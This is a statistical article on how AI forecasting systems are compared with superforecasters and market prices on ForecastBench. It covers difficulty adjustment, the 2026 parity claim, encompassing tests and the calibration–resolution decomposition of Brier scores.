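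The institute tested its adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ranking was known. Adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was 0.64 for raw Brier scores, 0.78 for the Brier skill score, and 0.81 for a peer score, which compares forecasters with others on the same question. This is good evidence that the adjustment improves the overall ranking, but weaker evidence about the order of two forecasters with nearly equal scores, since a correlation of 0.91 still allows many forecasters with adjacent ranks to be in the wrong order.

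Dominus also checked the equal-difficulty assumption on 423,396 real forecasts. When the market's squared error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only 0.67. Some of this is expected, because when the market prices an event at 0.95 and it doesn't happen, any less confident forecaster has a smaller error. But the pattern remained when Dominus grouped the questions by price, without using the outcomes. Relative to the market, the average forecaster did 0.035 better on the questions where the market was least certain than on those where it was most certain. Among the 90 strongest entries, the difference was 0.013.

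A forecaster with many uncertain questions could therefore get a misleadingly good adjusted score. The superforecasters did not benefit from this, since their adjusted market score barely moved, from −0.0173 to −0.0179, when Dominus corrected for their mix of questions. The correction does not cover the dataset half, where the chains are longer.

### The parity announcement of July 2026

The institute based its parity announcement of 16 July 2026 on the tournament leaderboard. A footnote to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives one-sided bootstrap p-values for the hypothesis of equal accuracy:

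| Developer | p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two submissions) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

None of the four p-values is low enough to reject equal accuracy. But a p-value of 0.14 would also be unsurprising if the superforecasters were moderately better, and the announcement includes no equivalence test that could rule this out.

Cassi ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, but Dominus's figures show that the gap between them is very uncertain. Cassi's average penalty was 0.0220 lower than the market's (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 lower (0.0016 to 0.0354). These intervals imply a standard error of about 0.009 for each difference. Because Cassi and the superforecasters answered different questions, the variances add, and the standard error of the gap is about 0.012. Cassi's lead of 0.0047 therefore has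 a 95% interval from roughly −0.020 to 0.029. At the lower end, the superforecasters would be ahead by as much as their overall lead over GPT-4.5 in October 2025 (0.081 against 0.101).

The superforecasters' overall score is imprecise mainly because only 57 of their market questions have resolved, and these count for as much in the score as their 521 dataset questions. If scores varied equally on both kinds of question and all the questions were independent, the 57 market questions would contribute 90% of the variance in that overall score.

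The institute acknowledged several of these problems in the announcement, saying that its extrapolation from the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping intervals fit parity better than AI superiority. "Likely parity" is a fair description of the leaderboard if it means that no clear human lead remains, but the data are too imprecise to show that humans and AI are equal within a small margin.

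### Good Judgment's objections

The company Good Judgment has published the most detailed criticism of the comparison. It sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in their staying ahead of AI.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects mainly to the human baseline. It says that forecasters in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's own superforecasters discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. By its count, each question averaged about eight forecasters, compared with at least 16 in Good Judgment's most basic commercial projects. A difficulty adjustment can't correct for this, because it estimates how well the same people would have done on other questions under the same conditions. The parity claim therefore applies to the 2024 exercise, not to the best that superforecasters can do.

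A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* raised the opposite objection, that comparing one model with a crowd's median is unfair because the median usually beats most of the crowd's members. This applies less to the leading systems. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that Cassi combined several models and that xAI averaged eight forecasts from Grok.

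Good Judgment also objects that the types of dataset questions are now public. The superforecasters first saw them in 2024, while developers can now design systems for the known data sources and templates. Any resulting gain would count as skill on ForecastBench, even if it didn't carry over to other questions. The institute agrees that market questions are in some ways the better test of humanlike forecasting, and it planned to update the dataset questions in autumn 2026. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are much like the dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

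The third objection is that AI developers get many attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a participant in one of the institute's surveys: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." This is the winner's curse again, and it affects only the AI side because the superforecaster median had a single attempt. Suppose ten equally good AI systems had Cassi's standard error on market questions and shared half of their variance. The top scorer would look about 0.010 better than it was, which is twice Cassi's lead over the superforecasters. The 50-day wait removes some early flukes but does not correct for choosing the best of many scores. In its survey report, the institute acknowledged that respondents had raised both the repeated attempts and the frozen baseline.

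### Why the human index fell from 80.3 to 75.6

In April 2026 Good Judgment cited a clear human lead on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts.

The published index is not calculated from the adjusted score alone, which is often negative and so has no square root. The institute first adds the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, C:

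index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

On their 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. This number is essentially fixed. But C changes whenever more questions resolve, and it rose by 37% between April and August because the market's errors on the wider pool of questions had grown:

| | Adjusted score | C | Sum | Index |
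|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | −0.0173 | 0.0561 | 0.0388 | 80.3 |
| August | −0.0173 | 0.0769 | 0.0596 | 75.6 |

On any given date, C is the same for every entry and does not affect the market ranking, but figures from different dates are not comparable. Cassi's index of 76.6 in August was one point better than the superforecasters' index on the same day, though much lower than their 80.3 in April. An AI entry first passed them on 29 June, 50 days after the date in the name of Cassi's submission, 10 May. The lead therefore probably changed because that entry became eligible, not because of the drift.

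The drift also changes the size of the gaps. Good Judgment converted the April figures back to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the best AI system's error was about 50% larger. With the August value of C, the same difference in adjusted scores would give Brier scores of 0.060 and 0.079, so the AI system's error would be only 33% larger, and the gap in the index would shrink from 4.5 points to 3.8. The adjusted scores are better to quote because the drift doesn't change the gaps between them.

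Even when the scores are fixed, the choice of scale can affect a forecast of when AI will catch up. When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the index in March 2026, its projected date for parity moved from March to May 2027 without any new data, because a trend that is straight in Brier scores is curved in the index. The institute's original post also described the index as a proper score, but the institute conceded the error after a reader pointed out that taking a square root can break this property. For a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. ForecastBench averages the scores before taking the root, so its ranking is unaffected.

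### The next superforecaster round

The institute announced a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. On 19 November the writer Scott Alexander, who had recently spoken with people at the institute, still relied on the July announcement for ForecastBench. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites that announcement and a separate tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the claim that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" the best humans on traditional questions. The words "or beat" go further than the institute did.

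A new round would allow paired tests between superforecasters and current systems, like those FutureEval already runs with professional forecasters. It would also remove the chains of intermediate models and the two-year gap. Good Judgment argues that forecasts from another single round would become outdated too, and proposes a continuing competition in which forecasters can update their answers.

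One round would also have too few market questions to separate two closely matched forecasters. The 2024 set had 90, and Dominus's interval implies that the superforecasters' adjusted scores on the resolved ones have a standard deviation of about 0.065. If the differences between superforecasters and a leading AI system varied by the same amount, a test with 90 resolved questions would have 80% power only for gaps of at least about 0.019, which is larger than the superforecasters' advantage over the market. Detecting a gap of 0.0047, Cassi's lead in August, with the same power would take about 1,500 questions.

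## Whether a forecaster improves on the price it was shown

ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard gives each model the current market price with every market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, then the best model on these questions, mostly repeated that price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of 122 matched them exactly. The prices were accurate, so GPT-4.5 scored well, but anyone who knew the price would have learned almost nothing from the model.

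### The score for copying

The Brier skill score detects copying if its reference is the market price instead of the base rate, because a forecaster that repeats the price then scores exactly zero. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so the superforecasters' skill score was 0.17.

ForecastBench's adjusted market score makes the same comparison by subtraction, but the published Brier Index doesn't show which value corresponds to no difference from the market price, so Dominus worked it out. The price in the prompt is about ten days old when forecasts are due, while the adjustment uses the price on the due date. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the older one had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. In August 2026, copying the older price would have earned an index of 70.9, and copying the newer one 72.3. Of the 273 leaderboard entries,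 204 scored no better than 70.9. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above 70.9, and Cassi scored 5.7 above it.

ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, with and without the price in the prompt. Adding the price improved 29 of 30 runs, by a median of 15.7 index points. The median index was 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 for always forecasting 0.5, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged scores 70.9, so the typical model would have done better by doing that. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) also found that models without the price did badly on 208 questions from the prediction market Manifold, with Brier scores 1.6 to 2.6 times that of the market price at each model's training cutoff.

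A skill score shows which forecasters beat the market, but it doesn't change their order, because subtracting the market's penalty shifts every average by the same amount if everyone answers the same questions. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) gives an example from ForecastBench's July 2024 round, where ranking the entries by their edge over the market would have produced the same list. The market price had a penalty of 0.069, lower than all 130 combinations of model and prompt. The best of these, from GPT-4o, had 0.100, and 14 of the top 15 had the price in their prompts.

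### Weighing a forecast against the price

A forecaster can lose to the market and still know something that the traders don't. An encompassing test looks for such knowledge in the disagreements between forecast and price. A simple version fits this regression:

outcome − price = a + w × (forecast − price) + error

Here w is the forecast's weight in a blend with the price, whose weight is 1 − w. The null hypothesis is w = 0, meaning that the price encompasses the forecast, and the usual alternative is w > 0.

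Here is an invented forecaster that disagrees with the market by 0.3 on every question. The blend gives the forecast a weight of one third:

| Question | Outcome | Price | Forecast | Blend | Price's penalty | Forecast's penalty | Blend's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 2 | No | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 3 | No | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
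| 4 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | | | 0.135 | 0.165 | 0.125 |

The forecaster is worse than the market, with a skill score of −0.22, but the blend is better than either. The forecaster was closer to the outcome than the price was in questions 1 and 2, where the price was furthest off, and further from it in questions 3 and 4. The regression gives a = 0 and w = 1/3, the weight used in the table.

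When a is zero, the forecaster on its own beats the market only if w is above one half. If w is between zero and one half, the forecaster's disagreements with the price are useful but too large. If the forecaster always copies the price, there are no disagreements from which to estimate w.

Four questions are too few to establish any of this. If the same pattern held over 40 independent questions, the one-sided test of w would be barely significant at the 5% level. A Diebold-Mariano test on those questions would find no significant difference between the forecaster and the market (p = 0.4), because it tests whether one is more accurate than the other.

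This version of the test can mislead when the price is biased. If prices were too extreme, a constant forecast of 0.5 would receive weight because it pulls them towards the middle, even though it contains no information. Clements and Harvey therefore also consider a more general regression in which the weights on the price and the forecast need not add up to one. They show that the versions can give different results for the same forecasts. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) replaces both recession forecasts with their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits a curve that keeps the combined probability between 0 and 1.

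### The search through 527 entries

Dominus tested all 527 ForecastBench entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions, using 423,396 resolved market forecasts. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better.

Each entry is compared with the price on the due date, which was not in any prompt. An entry that copied the older price from its prompt would score about 0.008 worse than the due-date price, and with enough questions this would count as a significant loss. Some of the 442 entries may therefore have matched the price they were shown.

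The absence of significant winners is weaker evidence than the number of losers. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), even a good forecaster's advantage over a well-calibrated market is likely to be only about 0.01 to 0.03 in Brier score. A test of an entry with 57 questions and the same spread of scores as the superforecasters would have 80% power only if the advantage were at least 0.024, even without correcting for the other 526 tests.

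In uncorrected tests of 527 entries, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017) were significantly better than the market, and 437 entries were significantly worse. Finding two better entries is unremarkable, because chance would produce about that many among the 90 entries that were not significantly worse, even if none had a real advantage.

Someone who tested only two entries, chosen beforehand, would expect about 0.05 such flukes instead of two. Both results would pass Holm's procedure for two tests, which uses p-value limits of 0.025 and 0.05. Dominus argues this is the fairer reading because other people had already singled out both entries. The Forecasting Research Institute named Cassi in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, and Good Judgment named the superforecasters in its reply.

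This argument works better for the superforecasters than for Cassi. The superforecaster median has been the benchmark's human reference since 2024. The institute named Cassi because it topped the leaderboard, and most of the questions in Dominus's test are presumably the ones that put it there. Cassi's result is therefore still subject to the winner's curse, although its p-value is lower. A clean test would use only questions that resolved after the July announcement.

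The correction also depends on which tests it groups. Dominus's result implies separate lists for wins and losses. In a single list, the hundreds of losses would raise the Benjamini-Hochberg limit to about 0.04, and both wins would pass even with their p-values doubled to cover both directions. But a 5% false discovery rate allows about 20 false results in a list that long, and both wins could be among them, so separate lists are better for a claim about beating the market.

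### Resemblance to a price

Of 531 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and one anonymous submission was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. This doesn't prove that the systems copied the price. Half of the market questions had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, where most competent forecasts will be close to the price anyway. A system may also have reached the same number as the market by using the same news. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so readers can't tell from the scores whether a system used the price in the question, looked up a newer one or ignored both.

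The superforecasters saw the prices too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

A system's written reasoning can be more direct evidence of whether it relied on the price. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system was about as accurate as the market on American interest-rate decisions. The system's explanation of its forecast for the April 2026 meeting included the words "relied heavily on market-based trackers". This doesn't settle whether the system added anything, because a forecaster can start from the price and improve it.

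### Information beyond the price

Vaticinus, a company that develops forecasting systems, tried to measure how much language models add. Its method fits one logistic regression that predicts outcomes from the log-odds of the price, and a second that also includes the log-odds of the model's forecast. The added information is the improvement in the average log score:

gain = log score using the price − log score using the price and the forecast

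Fitting an extra variable improves the score on the same data even if the variable is noise. The average improvement from noise is about 1/(2N) for N questions, or 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28. Vaticinus subtracts this amount. The correction matters because the typical superforecaster in the data answered only about 28 market questions.

Over 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, the models' average gain was 0.0046 before the correction and 0.0012 after it, and it did not rise with newer models. The 23 superforecasters in the July 2024 round had an average corrected gain of 0.091. For an event priced at 50%, a gain of 0.091 is like raising the probability of the actual outcome to 54.8%, while the models' corrected gain would raise it to only 50.06%. On the 56 questions that both groups answered, the superforecasters' average gain was 0.087 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.004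 to 0.177.

The age of the price may explain much of the superforecasters' gain. Vaticinus appears to use the price from the prompt, which scored 0.131 on those 56 questions, compared with 0.087 for the superforecaster median. Dominus gives 0.100 for the due-date price on almost the same questions. Against that newer price, the superforecasters' lead is less than half as large. The superforecasters could have read ten more days of news, which most of the models could not access. Systems from outside teams, several of which search the web, had a higher average gain of 0.0040, but the difference depends heavily on one round.

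In the same analysis, Vaticinus found that the encompassing weight can't rank individual models reliably. It split the questions into random halves, estimated every model's weight in each half and compared the two rankings. Their average correlation was 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. When a forecast stays close to the price, the regression can't separate their contributions, so small changes in the data shift the weight from one to the other. The gain was even less reliable for single models, with a correlation of 0.09, so Vaticinus uses it only for groups with thousands of forecasts.

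### Blends of model and market forecasts

The strongest evidence that a model can improve on market prices comes from one system's own developers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested the system on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, where it scored 0.126 and the market scored 0.111 (lower is better). The best blend of the two gave the system a weight of 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47) and scored 0.106 on questions left out of the fitting. On ForecastBench's market questions, the system scored 0.075 and the price scored 0.097, and adding the price to the system's forecast did not help. However, the interval for the price's weight ran from 0 to 0.58, so the data don't rule out a useful contribution from the market.

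Leaks are a serious concern because these questions had already resolved when the system answered them, and a leaked outcome would look exactly like information that the market lacked. The developers checked for leaks on ForecastBench questions and found almost no effect. However, *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) found that search engines' date filters often fail. In searches repeated after 60 questions had settled, with filters set to exclude later pages, one search service returned results that effectively revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions.

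Tao and colleagues avoided this by saving search results while the questions were still open. They gave the results to four models, without the market price, and scored the forecasts on 144 questions:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of the four models | 0.219 |
| Half models, half market | 0.189 |
| 20% models, 80% market | 0.179 |
| Market | 0.176 |

A blend's Brier score is a quadratic function of the weight, so these figures also give the best weight for the models, which is slightly below zero. Over all the dates on which the models forecast, the best weight is about zero. When Tao and colleagues showed the price to one of the models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model kept about half of its disagreement with the market. Its score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's.

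They also simulated buying whenever a model's forecast differed from the price by more than 5 percentage points and selling at the next collection date, two days later. The trades lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar, partly because prices tended to move away from the models' forecasts. There were exceptions, such as when reviews pushed one product's Metacritic score above the threshold in a question and the models raised their forecasts sharply while the market stayed below 50%.

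Whether a forecast improves on the market price may depend on the market. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that combining the price with a model's forecast improved predictions in markets on whether particular words would come up in companies' earnings calls. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) found that a prediction market on American flu cases added nothing to FluSight, an ensemble of epidemiological forecasts. The best blend of the two gave the market a weight of zero under both the Brier and log scores.

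## Splitting a score into calibration, resolution and uncertainty

A forecaster can tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones and still score badly because its probabilities are too high or too low, as DeepSeek did on the cancer trials. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that measures this ability and miscalibration separately by splitting the Brier score into calibration error, resolution and uncertainty.

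### Murphy's formula

Suppose a forecaster uses only K different probabilities, such as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The questions then fall into K groups, one for each probability. The formula uses these symbols:

- N is the total number of questions.
- Pₖ is the k-th probability, and nₖ is the number of questions that received it.
- fₖ is the share of those nₖ questions on which the event happened.
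- b is the base rate over all N questions.

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

Each Σ is a sum over the K groups. The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero if the event happens on 70% of the questions given a forecast of 0.7, on 30% of those given 0.3, and so on. Murphy called it "reliability", although a larger value is worse. The second sum is the resolution, which is large when the groups have very different outcome rates. It is subtracted because higher resolution improves the score. The last term is the uncertainty component, which equals the Brier score of always forecasting the base rate.

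The proof reuses the algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper. With the outcome rate f in place of the forecaster's belief, the average penalty within one group is

(P − f)² + f(1 − f)

Averaging (P − f)² over all questions gives the calibration error. The other term, f(1 − f), equals f − f². The average of f over all questions is b, and the average of f² is b² plus the resolution, which is the variance of f. The average of f(1 − f) is therefore the uncertainty, b − b², minus the resolution.

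Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* explains the decomposition more simply by comparing the scores of three forecasts for the same questions: the original, a recalibrated version that replaces each Pₖ with fₖ, and the constant base rate. The calibration error is the original forecast's score minus the recalibrated forecast's score, and the resolution is the base rate's score minus the recalibrated forecast's score. A forecaster therefore beats the base rate only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error.

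### Two forecasters who both score 0.21

Forecasters A and B answer the same 200 questions, and the event happens on half of them. A forecasts a probability of 0.7 on 100 questions, where the event happens 70 times, and 0.3 on the other 100, where it happens 30 times. B forecasts a probability of 0.9 on 100 questions, where the event happens 75 times, and 0.1 on the other 100, where it happens 25 times.

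| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.15² = 0.0225 |
| Resolution | 0.20² = 0.04 | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| Uncertainty component | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.21 | 0.1875 |

A and B would tie on a leaderboard, and a Diebold-Mariano test would find no difference between them. But B is better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, an advantage it loses because its forecasts are too extreme. Someone who knew B's record could replace every 0.9 with 0.75 and every 0.1 with 0.25, which would lower B's score to 0.1875, while no such adjustment would improve A's score.

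0.1875 is a best case, because the correction is fitted to the outcomes of the same 200 questions. In practice, a user has to learn the correction from earlier questions and assume that B's forecasts will stay too extreme by the same amount. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) recommends fitting the correction on separate data for this reason.

They also give an example in which a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores poorly. An event has a probability of 0.9 in half of the cases and 0.1 in the other half, and the forecaster always says 0.5. Its expected Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for one that gives each case its true probability. Recalibration can't close the 0.16 gap, because the forecast is the same in every case.

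The uncertainty component is the same for every forecaster on a given set of questions, so any gap between two forecasters' Brier scores comes from differences in calibration error, resolution or both. A score can be lower than the uncertainty component, because a forecaster who knew every outcome would have a resolution equal to that component and a Brier score of zero.

Siegert's version uses only score differences, so it also works for the log score. B's log score is 0.655, which splits into a calibration error of 0.092, a resolution of 0.131 and an uncertainty component of 0.693.

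### Forecasts that are all different

Murphy's formula needs groups of questions with identical forecasts. Many models give dozens of different probabilities, so evaluators usually sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and use the average forecast in each bin as Pₖ.

The three parts then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, because the formula describes a forecaster who rounds every forecast to its bin's average. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, derive the missing terms:

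Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty + V − C

V is the average squared difference between a forecast and the average forecast in its bin. C is twice the average product of the unsquared difference and the outcome's difference from the average outcome in that bin. C is positive when, within a bin, events with higher forecasts happen more often, which is information that rounding discards.

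In one example, climate models forecast whether the surface of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than usual. The 4,928 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. With all the forecasts in one bin, the resolution is zero by definition, and the three parts add up to 0.25 instead of 0.19. The missing terms that account for the difference shrink as the number of bins grows.

Stephenson and colleagues add the within-bin terms to the resolution, while in Siegert's score differences they are part of the calibration error. Two evaluators with the same data and the same bins can therefore publish different values for calibration and resolution. If the published components don't add up to the published score, unreported within-bin terms are a likely reason.

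### Calibration error from noise alone

A perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually appear slightly miscalibrated. If it gives a probability of 0.7 on ten questions, the event will often happen on six or eight of them instead of seven. The observed share has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3/10, or 0.021, so the squared gap between the forecast and the observed share averages 0.021 even though the true gap is zero.

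The expected calibration error of a perfectly calibrated forecaster is the sum of fₖ(1 − fₖ) over all groups, divided by N, where fₖ is the true rate in group k and N is the number of questions. It increases with the number of groups and decreases with the number of questions. For forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, it is about 0.017 with 100 questions and 0.001 with 1,500. The figure for 100 questions is three-quarters of the calibration error forecaster B got from saying 0.9 when the true rate was 0.75.

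The same noise makes the groups look more different from each other than they are, which tends to inflate the resolution. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the standard formula overestimates the calibration error, underestimates the uncertainty component, and can err in either direction on the resolution. They propose a correction in two steps:

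1. Subtract (1/N) Σ nₖfₖ(1 − fₖ)/(nₖ − 1) from both the calibration error and the resolution.
2. Add b(1 − b)/(N − 1) to both the resolution and the uncertainty component.

The changes cancel, so the Brier score stays the same. For forecaster B, with 100 questions in each group, the calibration error falls only from 0.0225 to 0.0206.

With few questions the correction matters much more. Siegert analysed forecasts of whether each European summer from 1983 to 2009 would be warmer than the one before, using five bins for the 27 forecasts. Applying the correction to his counts gives:

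| | Standard formula | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.023 | −0.010 |
| Resolution | 0.125 | 0.103 |
| Uncertainty component | 0.241 | 0.251 |

Two of the corrected values are impossible, since a calibration error can't be negative and b(1 − b) can't exceed 0.25. The corrected calibration error came out negative because the apparent error of 0.023 is smaller than the 0.032 expected from noise alone, so these 27 forecasts are no evidence of miscalibration.

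Ferro and Fricker prove that no correction can remove the bias completely. Their own correction has to skip any group with only one question, because the noise can't be estimated from a single outcome. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) suggests a modification that keeps all three parts within their possible ranges.

That paper also shows how much random error remains. In 100 simulated datasets of 250 forecasts, the true calibration error was 0.034. The standard formula overestimated it by 0.003 on average, and the corrected one underestimated it by 0.001. But the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.012 across datasets with either formula, so an estimate from a few hundred questions can easily be off by a third.

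### Expected calibration error and the number of bins

Many AI papers report the expected calibration error, or ECE, instead of Murphy's term. It is the average gap between forecast and outcome rate, without squaring:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |Pₖ − fₖ|

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, uses this formula with ten bins. Forecaster A has an ECE of 0 and B has an ECE of 0.15. Noise inflates this measure too. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.10 on 100 questions and 0.06 on 300.

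Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide real errors. If an evaluator put all of B's forecasts in one bin, B's exaggerations in the two directions would cancel. The average forecast would equal the base rate of 0.5, and the ECE would be zero. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports underestimates of this kind even with 15 bins.

The best number of bins grows with the number of questions, according to simulations in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). One rule, which *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) includes among its checks, is to use the cube root of the number of questions, which gives four bins for 99 questions and 11 for 1,500. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that even with the best number of bins, the guaranteed error of binned estimates shrinks only with the cube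 root of the sample size. Halving it therefore takes eight times as many questions, compared with four times for a standard error.

Language models add another difficulty because their stated confidence clusters at a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's stated confidence on MMLU was mostly 90, 95 or 100%. A small shift in a bin's boundary can therefore move a large share of the answers into a different bin, and the ECE differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins.

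The choice can change a comparison. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of estimating whether a model's answer is correct, using 842 questions. Two of them were the model's stated confidence, after recalibration, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity:

| | Stated confidence | Internal probe |
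|---|---|---|
| ECE, 10 bins | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| ECE, 15 bins | 0.037 | 0.050 |
| Murphy's calibration error | 0.0017 | 0.0022 |
| Resolution | 0.032 | 0.052 |
| Brier score | 0.171 | 0.152 |

With ten bins, the probe and stated confidence are almost equally well calibrated, but with 15 the probe looks clearly worse. Both calibration errors in Murphy's decomposition are about as small as noise alone would produce with 842 questions. The probe's advantage in resolution is much larger, which gives it the better Brier score. Stated confidence would have ranked first by ECE, but its ECE was low mainly because it stayed close to the base rate, which a forecaster could do without learning anything about the individual questions.

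### Bins chosen by isotonic regression

Changing the number of bins from 9 to 10 or 11 drastically altered the plot of outcome rates against rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. In 2021, Dimitriadis and colleagues published a method that removes the need to choose the number of bins. It uses isotonic regression, which assumes only that events with higher forecasts are at least as likely to happen as events with lower ones, and finds the recalibrated probabilities that best fit the outcomes.

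The calculation is simple enough to do by hand:

1. Sort the questions by forecast and treat each outcome as its own group.
2. If a group has a lower average than the group before it, merge the two and use their joint average.
3. Repeat until the averages never fall.

Here it is for six invented forecasts:

| Forecast | Outcome | After first merge | After second merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
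| 0.3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outcomes at 0.3 and 0.4 are in the wrong order, so the procedure merges them into a group with an average of 0.5. The next outcome is 0, which is below 0.5, so the procedure adds it to the group and the average falls to 1/3. The averages now rise from 0 to 1/3 to 1, and the procedure stops. Questions with the same final value form a bin.

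The Brier score is 0.187 for the original forecasts, 0.111 for the recalibrated ones and 0.25 for always forecasting the base rate. The calibration error is 0.187 − 0.111 = 0.076, and the resolution is 0.25 − 0.111 = 0.139. The parts always add up exactly and are never negative. If the outcome rates already rise from each distinct forecast to the next, as they do for A and B, the results are the same as Murphy's.

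The method doesn't remove the bias from small samples. In the example, it turns a forecast of 0.1 into certainty based on one outcome. Since the calibration error can't be negative, noise makes it positive even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore simulate outcomes assuming the stated probabilities are correct, then apply the method to each simulated set to see how much apparent miscalibration arises by chance.

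They also applied the method to four sets of Niamey rain forecasts, with 86 forecasts in each set:

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather centre's ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
| Past rain frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| Ensemble with statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
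| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.189 |

Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.244, the uncertainty component, and the European centre's ensemble, one of the world's leading forecasting systems, did worse than that. It was last by Brier score but had the second-highest resolution, and perfect recalibration would have moved it to second place. The statistical correction reduced the ensemble's calibration error by 0.048 but lowered its resolution by 0.014. With only 86 forecasts, none of these components is estimated precisely.

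### Resolution from mixing question types

A forecaster can get high resolution by knowing that some types of event happen more often than others, without being able to tell which events of a given type will happen. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands on which nobody can predict the weather. Forecasters know only that one island is usually warm and the other usually cold. Their forecasts have no skill when each island is scored separately. When Hamill and Juras pooled the islands, the forecasts showed skill on standard measures, and this apparent skill increased with the difference between the climates.

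Suppose half of the questions on a leaderboard belong to a type with a base rate of 0.1 and half to a type with a base rate of 0.9. A forecaster who recognizes the type but knows nothing else says 0.1 or 0.9 accordingly:

| | Both types together | Within each type |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.16 | 0 |
| Uncertainty component | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.09 |

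The forecasts and the Brier score are the same in both columns. Pooling raises uncertainty and resolution by 0.16 each, and the Brier skill score rises from 0 to 0.64.

Knowing which types of question usually resolve "no" can be useful to someone who has to sort a mixed pile of questions, but it doesn't help someone who asks about only one type. Pooling can also hide differences between forecasters. If a rival had a resolution of 0.02 within each type, the pooled comparison would be 0.18 against 0.16. That looks like a small improvement on an already skilful forecaster, even though the original forecaster has no resolution within types.

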